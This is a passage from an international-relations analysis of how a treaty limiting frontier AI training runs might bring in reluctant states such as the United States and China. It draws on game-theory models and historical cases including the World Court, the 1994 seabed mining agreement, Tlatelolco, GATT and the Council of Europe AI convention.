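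The agreement in the FAO report therefore stops at three members and achieves 57,200 out of a possible 200,000. The only punishment for leaving is that the remaining members cut somewhat less, and in a large group this does not hurt the leaver enough to deter it. Under other assumptions about costs and benefits, Barrett finds that many countries may sign, but only when full cooperation would improve little on what they would do anyway. When cooperation would achieve a great deal, each country is usually strongly tempted to leave the work to others. Deterring that would take a heavy penalty, which would also hurt the countries imposing it, so others may not believe they would impose it.

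This is less discouraging for AI, where two states matter most, because Barrett's model predicts that two countries will both sign. With the same numbers, each gets 800 if both are in the agreement and 600 if either leaves, because an agreement with one member is the same as no agreement. Barrett (1998) adds in *A Theory of International Co-operation* that the number of countries that can sustain full cooperation depends on the problem, and is fewer than three for some problems and at least 200 for others.

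However, the countries in the pollution example are identical and don't compete with each other. A state outside the Compute Agreement would benefit from its rival's caution, as the outsider benefits from cleaner air, and it could also overtake that rival. This makes leaving more tempting than in Barrett's example, particularly for a state that is already ahead.

An agreement can also attract members by requiring little of them. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argued in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that states choose which treaties to make, so a good record of compliance does not show that enforcement matters little. They compared this to a school orchestra that loses most of its rehearsal time but makes no more mistakes, because it has switched to easier pieces. They were responding to scholars who had found that states usually keep their treaties without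 much threat of punishment, and had concluded that enforcement matters little.

They measure a treaty's depth by how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two states start with tariffs of 100 percent and value each period at 95 percent of the one before. If they agree to cut tariffs by 5 percent, the threat of suspending the deal for two periods is enough to prevent cheating. Even the threat of ending the deal forever cannot prevent cheating on a cut of more than about 37 percent.

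Climate treaties show the same pattern. Nearly every state joined the UN's 1992 framework convention on climate change, which does not require any of them to cut emissions. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, calls compliance with it perfect. The Kyoto Protocol did require some cuts. After the United States announced that it would not ratify, Canada and Japan made generous credit for carbon absorbed by their land a condition of joining, so the treaty gained members by achieving less. Canada ratified, but in 2005 its emissions were still about 30 percent above its target.

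The drafters of the Compute Agreement could similarly set the limit above any training run that companies plan. The United States and China might then both sign, and at first they would comply without changing anything. As planned runs grew past the limit, it would begin to restrict companies, and each government would have to decide again whether membership was worth it. A shallow agreement might still be useful if it let inspectors start work before much was at stake. But early compliance would be weak evidence of what either state would do once the limit held back its companies.

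### The case that a leader will never join

McBride and Thierer (2025) argue in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* that the United States would be foolish to accept binding limits on its AI industry, because other nations would use them to catch up or move ahead. The conclusion that a leading state will never join requires four premises: its lead is real, the lead will last, winning is worth more to it than shared restraint, and it can manage the danger alone.

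The American lead seems real but fairly short. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts American models around seven months ahead of China's, relying on an estimate by Emberson (2026). That estimate alone cannot settle the matter, partly because a gap between models is weak evidence of which country has more chips or could train the next model sooner. Still, seven months is shorter than the fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale data centre, which Finke gives as a year. It is also much shorter than the time states often take to negotiate and ratify a treaty, so the gap could be quite different by the time an agreement took effect.

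It is more doubtful that the lead will last. McBride and Thierer themselves write that American dominance "is not a given" and take this as a reason to move faster, but it could equally be a reason to negotiate now. In the entry game, a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning stays out, but it joins if that chance falls to 70 percent. It can probably also get better terms while it is still ahead. McBride and Thierer would reply that illiberal states won't keep the agreement anyway. If they are right about compliance, the agreement is bad for the United States whatever the size of its lead.

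Joining could end the lead, which is a better reason for the leading state to refuse. If the limit were equal and fixed, American companies would reach it first and be held there while Chinese companies caught up. The United States would lose most of a seven-month lead within about seven months, at least in the size of training runs.

A short lead could still be decisive if AI systems begin to speed up their own development. Rendall and colleagues describe how a rapid "intelligence explosion" might give one state a decisive advantage over its rivals. But *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would be decisive only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which is also when humans are most likely to lose control of it. A government that thinks it is more likely to win because it expects such fast growth should therefore raise its estimate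 of the risk of catastrophe too. In the table, a leader with a 95 percent chance of winning a prize worth 1.5 should still join if it puts that risk above 30 percent.

A long lead may even make a state more willing to slow down. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, models a frontrunner and a laggard who each choose to race or pause, with racing carrying a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The pressure to race is strongest when the two are nearly level, because a small advantage in speed could decide the result. When the gap is wide, in some cases the frontrunner pauses while the laggard keeps racing in the hope of overtaking it.

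This seems to contradict the entry game, where a better chance of winning makes the leader less willing to join. But in the model by Roussel and colleagues, a pause slows the frontrunner and can still leave it likely to finish first, whereas joining in the entry game means giving up the chance to win. A leader with a comfortable margin might therefore accept delays for safety testing on its own, but still refuse a treaty that caps its progress until its rival reaches the same level.

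The result depends heavily on the premise that winning is worth more than shared restraint, but this premise has the least evidence behind it. Aarne and Petrie estimate that winning would be worth 2 to 10 times as much as shared restraint to a state that valued every additional resource equally, and about the same as shared restraint to a state that mainly wanted to keep its position. For a state with an 80 percent chance of winning, raising this ratio from 1.5 to 3 raises the level of danger at which joining pays from 17 to 58 percent. Outsiders don't know where either government falls in this range, and its own officials may not know.

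The United States may gain less from winning the AI race than the word "winning" suggests. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome the countermeasures protecting a rival's nuclear forces. A winner that could not disarm China would still have to bargain with it. *The Manhattan Trap* warns that if Beijing expected an American victory to be decisive, it might attack before the race was over. Trump's worry about destroying trillions of dollars of value is somewhat separate, since companies could keep selling and improving many AI products under a limit on the largest training runs.

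The leader can more plausibly manage some dangers alone than others. The United States can do much on its own to protect its networks against AI-assisted hacking. But being careful with its own systems would not alone protect it from a Chinese system that escapes human control. It could try to finish first and then use its superior systems to stop everyone else, but it would have to keep control of those systems while hurrying to stay ahead, and seven months is little time to do that carefully.

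The argument that a leader will never join is therefore too strong. It applies to a government that thinks catastrophe unlikely and the prize for winning the race very large, and the present American administration may well be one. But a modest change in the administration's estimate of the danger, or a decent offer from Beijing, could make joining the better choice if it values winning at around 1.5, though neither would be enough at 3.

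### Companies and other domestic interests

The models treat a state as one player with one set of beliefs. In practice, an agreement has to satisfy the president and enough of the people who can block it. If it goes to the Senate as a treaty, 34 senators can block it. Each of these people may weigh the danger and the prize differently, and companies try to influence both estimates.

In 2026 some of the companies that a limit would restrain asked for slower AI development. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said the long-term aim would be for the United States and China to put "a speed limit on the rate of AI progress", though he thought this would be very difficult. He wants to keep advanced chips from China, but he evidently does not think the United States can manage the danger alone. The Associated Press reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict access to their products in China and say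 the United States must protect its lead, but that both have also called for cooperation with China on safety.

These calls carry some weight because the companies would apparently be arguing against their own sales. But the companies could also benefit, since a joint limit would restrain their American competitors as well as the Chinese ones and might protect established developers against newcomers. A company also risks little by supporting a speed limit in general terms. Public support from a leading developer for a specific limit, with foreign inspectors in its own data centres, would be better evidence.

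Amodei proposes slowing down together while keeping the chip restrictions, which in the entry game means asking the laggard for a concession. The laggard expects 0.27 from racing, which suggests that it might accept quite unequal terms. Beijing's hostile response suggests that it rates its chances above 20 percent or cares about equal treatment for reasons outside the model. A social media account linked to Chinese state media wrote that serious talks could begin only after Washington showed that safety rules were equally effective for American companies.

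Other American interests favour continuing the race. Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, on the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". They also note that in 2024 a commission advising Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI first. Sacks argued that accepting commitments that nobody can check would "hand the whole ball game to China", which is a serious objection to a joint limit without good inspections. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank quoted by Roussel and colleagues, also warned of handing China an advantage, but it was arguing against a unilateral moratorium.

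Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has generally favoured some chip exports to China, and Trump consults its head, Jensen Huang. If an agreement gave China more chips in return for accepting inspections, Nvidia might support it and Anthropic might oppose it. Drafters therefore cannot count on the whole industry to support an agreement, even though producers' support helped some earlier treaties on chemicals.

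Public opinion may make it somewhat easier for a president to join a binding agreement. Roussel and colleagues report polling in which 64 percent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban and employs two of the paper's authors, ran the poll, although a separate Reuters/Ipsos survey supported the finding. People who agree with that statement may still oppose a treaty that lets Chinese inspectors into American data centres.

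The participation condition has to keep holding after the United States joins, because a later president may be able to withdraw without the Senate's consent. One president might sign because Chinese companies were catching up, and a successor might see a new technical advance and think the race was winnable again. The successor would make the same comparison with a higher estimate of the chance of winning, and could decide to leave.

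## Amending a treaty to bring in a state that refused it

When a state refuses a treaty because of particular terms, the members can offer to change those terms. Governments have tried this several times with hold-outs, which are states that have not joined but whose participation matters. Germany, Japan, Argentina and Brazil joined treaties after the members rewrote parts of them. The United States was the hold-out in two of the best-documented attempts, and it joined neither treaty.

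### Whom a change binds

An amendment in the strict sense changes a treaty's text for all its parties. The legal commentary *Article 39. General rule regarding the amendment of treaties* distinguishes this from a modification, in which some of the parties change the treaty only among themselves, and adds that the distinction is hard to apply in practice.

Governments often put an amendment into a separate treaty, called an amending protocol, which each state can choose whether to ratify. An implementing agreement is also a separate treaty, which its drafters present as a way of applying an earlier treaty, though it may in effect rewrite part of that treaty. A protocol for outside states leaves the original treaty unchanged and sets out a short list of promises for non-members to make. The United States, for example, cannot join Latin America's nuclear-free zone, but it can promise by protocol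 to respect it.

Article 40 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets the default rules for amending multilateral treaties. All the parties may take part in negotiating the change, and any state that could have joined the original treaty may join the amended one. The change binds only the parties that accept it. Between a party that accepts it and one that does not, the old text still applies.

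A problem arises when a hold-out joins after an amendment has taken effect but before every member has accepted it. The hold-out becomes a party to the new text, but unless it says otherwise, the old text governs its dealings with members that have not accepted the new one. Suppose the Compute Agreement let inspectors copy any file in a data centre, and the United States stayed out for that reason. Most members then ratify a protocol that forbids copying, but China does not. If the United States joined, China could still claim the right to copy American files. The United States could declare that it accepts only the new text, but then it and China would probably have no obligations to each other under the agreement.

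Drafters can avoid this by delaying the change until every old party has ratified it, as the members of the World Court did, although any one of them could then block it. They can also have new members accept both texts in a single step, as the states that rewrote the seabed mining rules did, and press old members to accept the new text. Some treaties, including the ozone treaty, let a vote change certain limits for every party.

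### The World Court

The Permanent Court of International Justice, usually called the World Court, began work in The Hague in 1922. It decided disputes between states and answered legal questions from the League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN, in advisory opinions. The United States had refused to join the League, and many senators feared that the court would tie the country to the League anyway.

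According to Lien's *The Senate Reservations in Geneva*, the Senate voted 76 to 17 in January 1926 to approve joining the court, on condition that the 48 other signatories accepted five reservations. A reservation is a statement by which a joining state excludes or changes part of a treaty for itself. Under the reservations in the Office of the Historian's *Senate Resolution No. 5* (1926), the United States would have no legal tie to the League, and Congress would decide the American share of the costs. The United States would also have an equal part in electing judges, a right to leave at any time and a veto over changes to the court's statute.

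The fifth reservation was the difficult one. It required the court to give advisory opinions in public and barred it from considering, without American consent, any request for an opinion on a question in which the United States "has or claims an interest". The United States could therefore have stopped an opinion simply by claiming an interest.

The signatories offered some concessions later in 1926, but Washington did not accept them all. In 1929 Elihu Root, a former secretary of state, drafted a new protocol. The resulting text, printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Accession of the United States of America to the Protocol of Signature* (1930), accepts all five reservations on stated terms and sets out a procedure for the fifth. The League would tell the United States about any proposal to ask the court for an opinion, and the two would discuss whether it affected American interests. If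 they had not had time to discuss it, the court would pause its proceedings. An American objection would count as much as a League member's vote against the request. If they still disagreed, the United States could leave without anyone treating its departure as unfriendly.

This was close to what the Senate had asked for, but not quite the same. League members had never settled whether a request for an opinion needed a unanimous vote. An American objection would block a request if unanimity was required, but might not if a majority was enough. The lawyer Philip Jessup took a more generous view in *New Protocol for American Accession to the Permanent Court of International Justice* (Jessup, 1930). He thought the League would have to drop a request once the United States had convinced it that American interests were affected. Even on that reading, the United States had to convince the League,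 whereas under the Senate's wording it only had to claim an interest.

Secretary of State Henry Stimson wrote that the protocol met the Senate's objections. Fifty states had signed by the time Jessup wrote, and the United States signed in December 1929. The United States and every state that had ratified the court's founding protocol had to ratify the new one before it could take effect. This rule would have prevented some members from being bound by the old text and others by the new, though one reluctant member could have delayed it for everyone. It also meant that the members would concede nothing if the United States stayed out.

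The Senate did not vote until January 1935. President Roosevelt urged it to consent, noting in his message (reproduced by ibiblio) that both parties had supported such a court for years. The foreign relations committee backed joining, but with another reservation on advisory opinions, according to Star (Christchurch)'s *U.S. and World Court* (1935). The final vote on 29 January was 52 to 36, seven short of the 59 needed for a two-thirds majority. Papers Past's *World Court* called the result perhaps the most serious reversal of Roosevelt's presidency.

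The Senate probably had a bloc large enough to defeat the protocol before the radio priest Charles Coughlin and the Hearst newspapers campaigned against it over a single weekend. On the Friday before that weekend, 37 senators voted for an amendment by George Norris that would have required a two-thirds Senate vote before any American dispute went to the court, as Voteview's *74th Congress > Senate > Vote 2* (1935) records. The Harvard Crimson's *The World Court* blamed the defeat on the weekend campaign, which may well have changed some votes.

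The Senate rejected a commitment that would have required very little. The United States had not accepted compulsory jurisdiction, so no state could have taken it to the court without its agreement. The terms were largely the Senate's own, but it had set them nine years earlier, and by 1935 many of the senators had changed and so had the public mood.

The accession protocol never took effect, but the other states went ahead with a companion protocol that revised the court's statute. The companion protocol entered into force in February 1936, according to the UK Parliament's *Protocol for the Revision of the Statute of the Permanent Court*.

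### The seabed mining rules

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, completed in 1982, covers navigation, fishing, pollution and much else. Its Part XI created the International Seabed Authority to control mining on the ocean floor beyond national limits. The United States liked most of the convention but refused to sign because of Part XI. The other major industrial states had similar objections and also stayed out.

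Informal talks began in 1990 and produced an implementing agreement in July 1994. President Clinton sent the agreement and the convention to the Senate that October. The State Department's report, in the U.S. Senate's *United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea* (1994), explains how the agreement addresses the American objections.

| American objection to Part XI | Change in the 1994 agreement |
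|---|---|
| The United States had too little influence over decisions | It gets a guaranteed seat on the Authority's executive body, and financial decisions need a consensus of the major contributors |
| Mining companies had to hand over technology | No mandatory transfer |
| The Authority could limit production | No production controls |
| The Authority would have its own mining company, the Enterprise, with help from member states | The United States and a few allies can block its activation; it follows the same rules as private companies, and states need not finance it |
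| American companies had no secure access to minerals | They get access on reasonable terms, and holders of American licences keep their claims on terms as good as the best that earlier claimants received |
| The organisation would be large and costly | It starts small and grows only as commercial interest in mining develops |

The drafters had to hurry because the original convention was due to enter into force on 16 November 1994 with the old mining rules. They had the new agreement apply provisionally from the same day. Under its article 4, any state that ratifies the convention from then on also accepts the agreement. States that had already ratified the convention had to accept the changes separately, but those that signed under a simplified procedure would become bound a year after the agreement's adoption unless they objected. The UN Treaty Collection's *Agreement relating to the Implementation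 of Part XI* shows Nigeria, Sri Lanka and more than a dozen others joining this way in July 1995.

Not every old member did so. The UN Treaty Collection lists 153 parties to the agreement, while the Congressional Research Service's *Implementing Agreements Under the United Nations Convention* (2026) counts 170 states and the European Union in the convention itself. Nearly twenty members, including Egypt, Iraq and Sudan, have therefore never formally accepted the new rules, and only the old Part XI binds them by default. In practice the Authority works under the 1994 rules. The mismatch has done little harm so far, probably because the Authority has not yet permitted full commercial mining.

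The lack of an industry also helps to explain why the old members gave up so much. The General Assembly adopted the agreement by 121 votes to none, with seven abstentions. Russia said in a declaration that commercial mining was at least ten to fifteen years away, so developing countries were giving up claims to a share of profits that did not yet exist. Members of a compute treaty would give up more by making concessions, because AI companies already earn a great deal from the models that a limit would affect.

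Most other industrial states joined within a few years. Germany did so in October 1994, France and Japan in 1996, and Britain in July 1997, soon after a change of government. Canada waited until 2003. China, which had signed on the same day as the United States, ratified in June 1996.

The United States has never ratified the convention. The Senate's foreign relations committee recommended approval in the Congress of 2003–04 and again in December 2007, but the full Senate has never voted on it. The committee held further hearings in 2012, and that year 34 Republican senators said they would oppose the convention, just enough to block it.

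Americans disagree about whether the 1994 agreement dealt with the objections. Clinton's officials said its legally binding changes met them, and George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state for most of his presidency, later agreed that the seabed rules were now acceptable. Edwin Meese and William Clark, who had also served under Reagan, replied in 2007 that Reagan's objections had gone well beyond mining. According to the Congressional Research Service, other opponents say the rules on mining, technology transfer and compulsory dispute settlement would still put the United States at a disadvantage.

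The supporters seem to have the better case on the mining rules, because the 1994 agreement removed the mandatory technology transfer and the production controls. The complaint about dispute settlement is harder to dismiss, because most of those rules lie outside Part XI and the agreement did not change them. However, the convention lets a state exclude disputes about military activities, and the State Department recommended doing so.

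Opponents also argue that the United States already enjoys most of the convention's benefits without joining. It treats much of the convention as customary law, and its ships use the same sea lanes as other countries' ships. No change to Part XI could answer this argument, because the argument is about how little a country loses by staying out. The outsiders in Barrett's pollution example also benefit without joining.

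Since 2025 the executive branch has also moved away from the convention. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up licences and permits for seabed mining in international waters under American law alone. The Authority replied that it alone had the legal mandate to regulate such mining. The United States can attend the Authority's meetings as an observer, but it has no vote and cannot get a mining contract from it. According to the Congressional Research Service, the measures pending in Congress as of January 2026 included a Senate resolution in favour of joining the convention and several bills that would write Trump's order into law or adapt it.

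The Senate has approved a narrower agreement on the oceans, which the United States signed in 1995 and ratified in August 1996. It covers fish stocks and also carries out parts of the convention, but states outside the convention can join it. This suggests that a state that refuses the main treaty may still accept a separate agreement on one subject. But the United States signed a similar agreement on marine biodiversity in 2023, and by January 2026 the Senate had not acted on it.

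### Latin America's nuclear-free zone

The Treaty of Tlatelolco of 1967 bans nuclear weapons from Latin America and the Caribbean. For more than two decades it did not bind Argentina or Brazil, the two countries in the region with the most advanced nuclear programs. Argentina had signed the treaty but not ratified it. Brazil and Chile had ratified it, but under its unusual terms it would not bind either of them until every state in the region had joined, unless they waived that condition, which neither did. Among other things, the three governments worried about intrusive inspections and keeping industrial information secret.

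The members amended the treaty three times between 1990 and 1992. The first amendment added the Caribbean to its official name, and the second opened it to Belize and Guyana, which the treaty had excluded because of territorial disputes. The third, in August 1992, dealt with the concerns of Argentina, Brazil and Chile. It gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sole power to carry out special inspections, which the zone's regional body could previously conduct as well. It also barred recipients of a government's reports from sharing them without that government's consent.

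Argentina and Chile became full parties in January 1994, and Brazil followed in May. Cuba stayed out until 2002. It complained of American hostility and the American naval base at Guantánamo Bay, and its neighbours could not fix either by changing the treaty's text.

The amendments were probably not the main reason Argentina and Brazil joined. Both had returned to civilian government in the 1980s. In 1990 they renounced nuclear explosions of any kind, and in 1991 they set up a joint body to inspect each other's nuclear sites. By the time of the third amendment, both governments had largely accepted what the treaty required. The amendment removed an obstacle for governments that already wanted to join.

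### Protocols for the nuclear powers

A nuclear-free zone is safer if the nuclear powers promise to leave it alone. Additional Protocol II to the Treaty of Tlatelolco, a separate agreement for states outside the region, commits them to respect the zone and not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against its members. All five officially recognised nuclear powers have ratified it, beginning with Britain in 1969 and the United States in 1971. France and China followed in 1974 and the Soviet Union in 1979, according to NTI's *Tlatelolco Treaty*.

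The nuclear powers also had objections, but they attached their own statements to the protocol instead of having its text changed. The United States preserved its position on rights of transit. It also said that its promise would not apply if a member of the zone attacked it with the support of a nuclear-armed ally, according to the International Peace Institute's *Tables of Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zones* (2010). The zone's members have never liked such statements, and in February 2026 their regional body, OPANAL (2026), again asked France, Russia, Britain and the United States to revise or withdraw those it considers contrary to the treaty. Latin America has therefore had binding promises from all five powers for more than 45 years, but with some exceptions.

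Southeast Asia has been much less successful. Ten states signed a similar treaty in 1995, with a protocol for the same five powers, none of which has signed it in the three decades since. The region's governments list three of the reasons in ASEAN's *Treaty on the Southeast Asia Nuclear Weapon-Free Zone*. The zone includes continental shelves and exclusive economic zones, whose limits are unclear in the South China Sea. The treaty might also restrict the passage of nuclear-powered ships, and the protocol would bar a nuclear power from firing nuclear weapons from inside the zone at targets outside it. The Diplomat's *Can the Southeast Asia Nuclear Weapon-Free Zone Bring China and the US Together* (2025) points out that several of these powers have accepted protocols for other zones, so they probably don't reject the idea of such zones.

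For years the Southeast Asian governments wanted all five powers to sign together and without reservations. In July 2023 they agreed to explore letting individual powers sign first if each promised in writing to make no reservations. Two years later Malaysia's foreign minister said China had committed to sign on those terms, and Malaysian state media reported that Russia had also agreed and that the United States was still reviewing the protocol, according to TRT World's *China to sign treaty on Southeast Asia nuclear weapons free zone*.

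No signature seems to have followed so far. *Southeast Asian Nuclear-Weapon-Free-Zone (SEANWFZ) Treaty (Bangkok Treaty)*, which NTI stopped updating in April 2026, lists none. Around September 2026, Cambodia's UN representative was still welcoming nuclear powers' readiness to sign, according to the Bulgarian site Novinata.bg.

One clear difference between the regions is that Latin America tolerated reservations and got five qualified promises, while Southeast Asia refused them and got none. But the Southeast Asian protocol is also more demanding, and it covers waters where the American and Chinese navies operate close to each other. That may be why China finds it easier than the United States to promise to sign without reservations. A ban on firing out of the zone, for example, would probably restrict the American navy more than the Chinese one.

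### Why some hold-outs joined

The hold-outs that joined each had a specific objection, which the members met or allowed them to set aside. Their governments also wanted to join, and nobody at home was both able and willing to stop them.

| Hold-out | Was the objection specific, and did the members meet it? | Did the government want to join? | Could anyone at home still block it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
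| United States, World Court | Specific and mostly met | Yes | Yes, the Senate | Stayed out |
| Germany, Japan and Britain, seabed rules | Specific and met | Yes, in Britain's case by 1997 | No | Joined |
| United States, seabed rules | Specific and largely met, though opponents disagree | Yes for much of the period, but not since 2025 | Yes, the Senate | Stayed out |
| Argentina, Brazil and Chile, Tlatelolco | Specific and met | Yes, by the early 1990s | No | Joined |
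| Five nuclear powers, Protocol II | Specific; they attached their own exceptions | Yes | No | Joined |
| Five nuclear powers, Southeast Asian protocol | Specific and not met | China and Russia reportedly; others unclear | Not tested | None has signed |

The seabed agreement is the most useful comparison, because the United States and the other industrial states received the same changes at the same time. Germany, Japan and Britain joined, so the text cannot have been the only thing keeping the United States out. The Senate's two-thirds rule is an obvious difference, though the comparison is imperfect because a country with the world's strongest navy may also have less need of a treaty that protects navigation.

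These are only a few treaties, and the condition about blocking is partly true by definition, since a state that has joined must have got past everyone who could have stopped it. The condition is more useful if negotiators can check it in advance. They could have counted 34 opponents of the seabed agreement in 2012, but Roosevelt's supporters in 1935 seem to have learned too late how few votes they had.

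### Amending a Compute Agreement that Washington has refused

Suppose twenty states, including China, have brought the Compute Agreement into force, but the United States has refused to join. The president gives three reasons: inspectors could copy American companies' files, a majority of members could vote to lower the limit on training runs, and the United States is ahead and does not want to stop.

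The members could do a lot about the first two. They could follow the third Tlatelolco amendment by choosing an inspecting body that the United States trusts more and forbidding that body to pass on what it learns. They could also follow the seabed agreement by giving the United States a permanent seat and letting it block any change to the limit, although China would surely want the same power.

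Better drafting can do little about the third reason. A lower limit for Chinese companies might help, but it would change the bargain, and China would bear the burden. An amendment that dealt only with inspectors and voting would probably not have changed Trump's mind in 2026, since he objected mostly to the cost and to losing the American lead.

Before they start redrafting, the members should therefore ask for a written answer on whether the president would join if they met the specific objections. Stimson gave them such an answer in 1929, but it was not enough because he did not control the Senate. The members would also need a realistic estimate of how senators would vote. If 34 seemed likely to refuse, the president might instead submit the agreement to both houses as ordinary legislation. Roosevelt's 52 votes were a clear majority, though short of the 60 that most bills need in today's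 Senate.

The members of the Compute Agreement should also act quickly once they know the American conditions. After the Senate stated its conditions for joining the World Court in 1926, the Court's members took more than three years to produce a protocol, and the Senate took another five to vote on it. About a third of Senate seats come up for election every two years, so if the Agreement's members could respond within the same two-year Congress, they would at least be dealing with the senators who had set the conditions.

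The protocol should take effect only when both the United States and China have ratified it. If China did not ratify, the old inspection rules would still apply between the two countries whose relations matter most. If the United States did not, the members would have weakened their agreement without bringing it in. The World Court's members protected themselves in this way, but they also required every existing member to ratify. The same requirement would let any of the twenty states block the Compute Agreement's protocol. It would be safer to require ratification only by the United States and China, and to have the other states agree in the original treaty that a vote can bind them to such a change.

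The seabed agreement is a worse model on this point. Its changes took effect whether or not the United States ratified, so it removed the provisions American companies most objected to while leaving the United States free to mine outside the rules. That made sense in 1994 because Germany, Japan and others wanted the same changes and did join. If only one state were holding out, the members would gain little by making concessions before it joined.

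If the United States still refused, the members could offer it a protocol for outside states. The United States might promise not to help its companies use data centres in member countries for training runs above the limit, and to warn the members about dangerous incidents. This would protect the inspection system inside the member states, but American companies could still exceed the limit at home. A limit on advanced AI would fail if the leading developers were outside it, unlike a nuclear-free zone, which can work while the nuclear powers keep their weapons elsewhere.

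Amendment might work better if China were the hold-out, because its legislature would be unlikely to refuse. China ratified the seabed agreement within two years of signing it. But one of China's main complaints is about American controls on chip exports, and an amendment could not relax those controls unless the United States were a member. As a member, it could offer to lift some of them in exchange for China joining.

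## Joining in part: optional duties, provisional membership and exit

Members of a treaty can bring in another state without amending the text by letting that state accept only part of it or withdraw easily. This is usually faster because the other members do not have to ratify anything new, but they have to judge whether a partial promise from a leading AI power is worth having.

### Reservations

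The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state joining a treaty make any reservation that the treaty does not forbid, as long as it is compatible with the treaty's object and purpose. Other members normally have twelve months to object, and silence counts as acceptance. Even if a member objects, the treaty still applies between the two states, apart from the provisions that the reservation covers, unless the objecting state refuses all treaty relations with the joining state.

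When a state makes a reservation to a treaty, the other parties are released from the same obligation towards that state. Suppose the United States joined the Compute Agreement but reserved the right to keep inspectors out of the Defense Department's data centres. China could then keep American inspectors out of its own military data centres without making any reservation itself. That might make the exception tolerable to both governments, but it would exempt some of the most worrying training runs from inspection.

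The Vienna Convention is stricter when a treaty has few parties and each joined only because the others accepted the whole text. Any reservation then needs every party's consent. The Compute Agreement might qualify, but its drafters would do better to state the rule on reservations in the text. Many treaties forbid reservations entirely, as the law of the sea convention does. This keeps every member's duties the same, though a government that wants an exception may get one by other means, as American senators did with the conditions they attached to the Chemical Weapons Convention.

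### Optional duties and separate protocols

An optional duty is part of a treaty's text but binds only the members that separately accept it. Every UN member, for example, is a party to the statute of the International Court of Justice, but each decides for itself whether to accept the court's jurisdiction over future disputes. The United States accepted it in 1946 and promised six months' notice before ending its acceptance. In April 1984, days before Nicaragua sued it for supporting armed rebels, the United States announced that it was excluding Central American disputes with immediate effect. The court ruled that the six months' notice still applied and took the case. In 1985 the United States gave notice that it was ending its acceptance.

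The optional clause allowed many states that would never have accepted compulsory jurisdiction to join the court's statute. The drawback for other members was that a state could drop the duty to accept the court's jurisdiction as soon as it mattered, while remaining a party to the rest of the statute.

Drafters can also move the demanding duties into separate protocols. The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a short general treaty with five protocols on particular kinds of weapon, and a state joins by accepting at least two of them. The United States ratified it in 1995 with two of the three original protocols, leaving out the one on incendiary weapons. It accepted that protocol in 2009, with a reservation that lets it use incendiary weapons against military targets located among civilians if it judges that they would do less harm than the alternatives.

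So the convention gained an important member early and more commitments from it later. But its members gave up uniform rules, so each has to compare protocols and reservations to know what another owes it. The Compute Agreement could also have separate protocols on reporting incidents, on inspections and on the limit itself. Washington would probably find the protocol on reporting incidents easiest to accept, and might not join the others. Requiring members to join a minimum number of protocols would help only if the protocol on the limit had to be one of them.

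### Provisional application and the GATT

States can agree to apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force or before they ratify it. A state can normally end provisional application by telling the others that it does not intend to join.

The most successful example is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which 23 governments negotiated in Geneva in 1947. They expected it to become part of a new International Trade Organization. An American statute let the president cut tariffs by agreement with other countries, but he needed Congress to change most other trade laws. To avoid waiting, eight countries, including the United States and Britain, signed a Protocol of Provisional Application that autumn and began applying the agreement in January 1948.

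The protocol made joining easier. Governments had to apply the tariff cuts and the rule of equal treatment among members in full, but they had to apply most of the other rules only "to the fullest extent not inconsistent with existing legislation". The United States could therefore keep some old laws that broke the rules. For instance, it went on charging extra duties on subsidised imports without first showing that the imports harmed American producers. Governments could also leave on 60 days' notice.

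President Truman gave up on the International Trade Organization in 1950 because Congress would not approve it. The GATT stayed in provisional use until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995, and the United States never left. During the 1950s, Congress wrote into several trade laws that it was neither approving nor disapproving the GATT.

The members gained a working agreement within months, but in exchange they tolerated old protections for decades. The clause on existing legislation did not excuse new laws, so it mostly stopped governments from moving further away from the rules. In 1955 the United States also obtained a broad waiver for its limits on farm imports.

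A similar clause would help the Compute Agreement much less. Some American laws conflicted with the GATT, whereas a training limit would face the problem that no law lets the president impose one. If Washington had to apply the limit only as far as existing legislation allowed, it might restrict chip exports and set conditions in government contracts, but private companies could probably keep training models above the limit.

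### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe adopted the first binding international treaty on AI in May 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the European Union. The treaty is meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its drafters made it easy to join by leaving many decisions to each party.

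Parties must apply the convention to their public authorities and to companies acting on the authorities' behalf. For all other companies, article 3 lets each party either apply the convention's principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures" to deal with the risks. A party must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and it can change the declaration later. The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us* calls this a "get-out clause". That is slightly too strong, because a party still has to do something about private companies, but the text gives little guidance on which measures would be too weak to count.

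Parties do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, although those activities should still respect international law. The convention also excludes national defence and most research on systems that nobody can use yet, so it hardly applies to the training runs that the Compute Agreement would limit. The remaining duties are often weakly worded. *The Artificial Intelligence Framework Convention*, from the London barristers' group Doughty Street Chambers, quotes the requirement that parties "seek to ensure that, as appropriate for the context" people know when they are dealing with an AI system. A government could claim to meet this requirement under almost any existing law.

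It is hard to establish how far the drafters made these choices to keep the United States in. The circumstantial evidence is fairly good for the rules on private companies. The United States took part as an observer and had no general federal AI law through which to carry out a duty to regulate all companies. Press reports at the time said that the American delegation wanted the convention to cover companies only in states that opted in. The final text came fairly close to that, and the United States signed on the first day. Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* argues that the setting of the negotiations affected how the treaty covers public authorities and private actors. That supports the general idea but does not show that American pressure was decisive.

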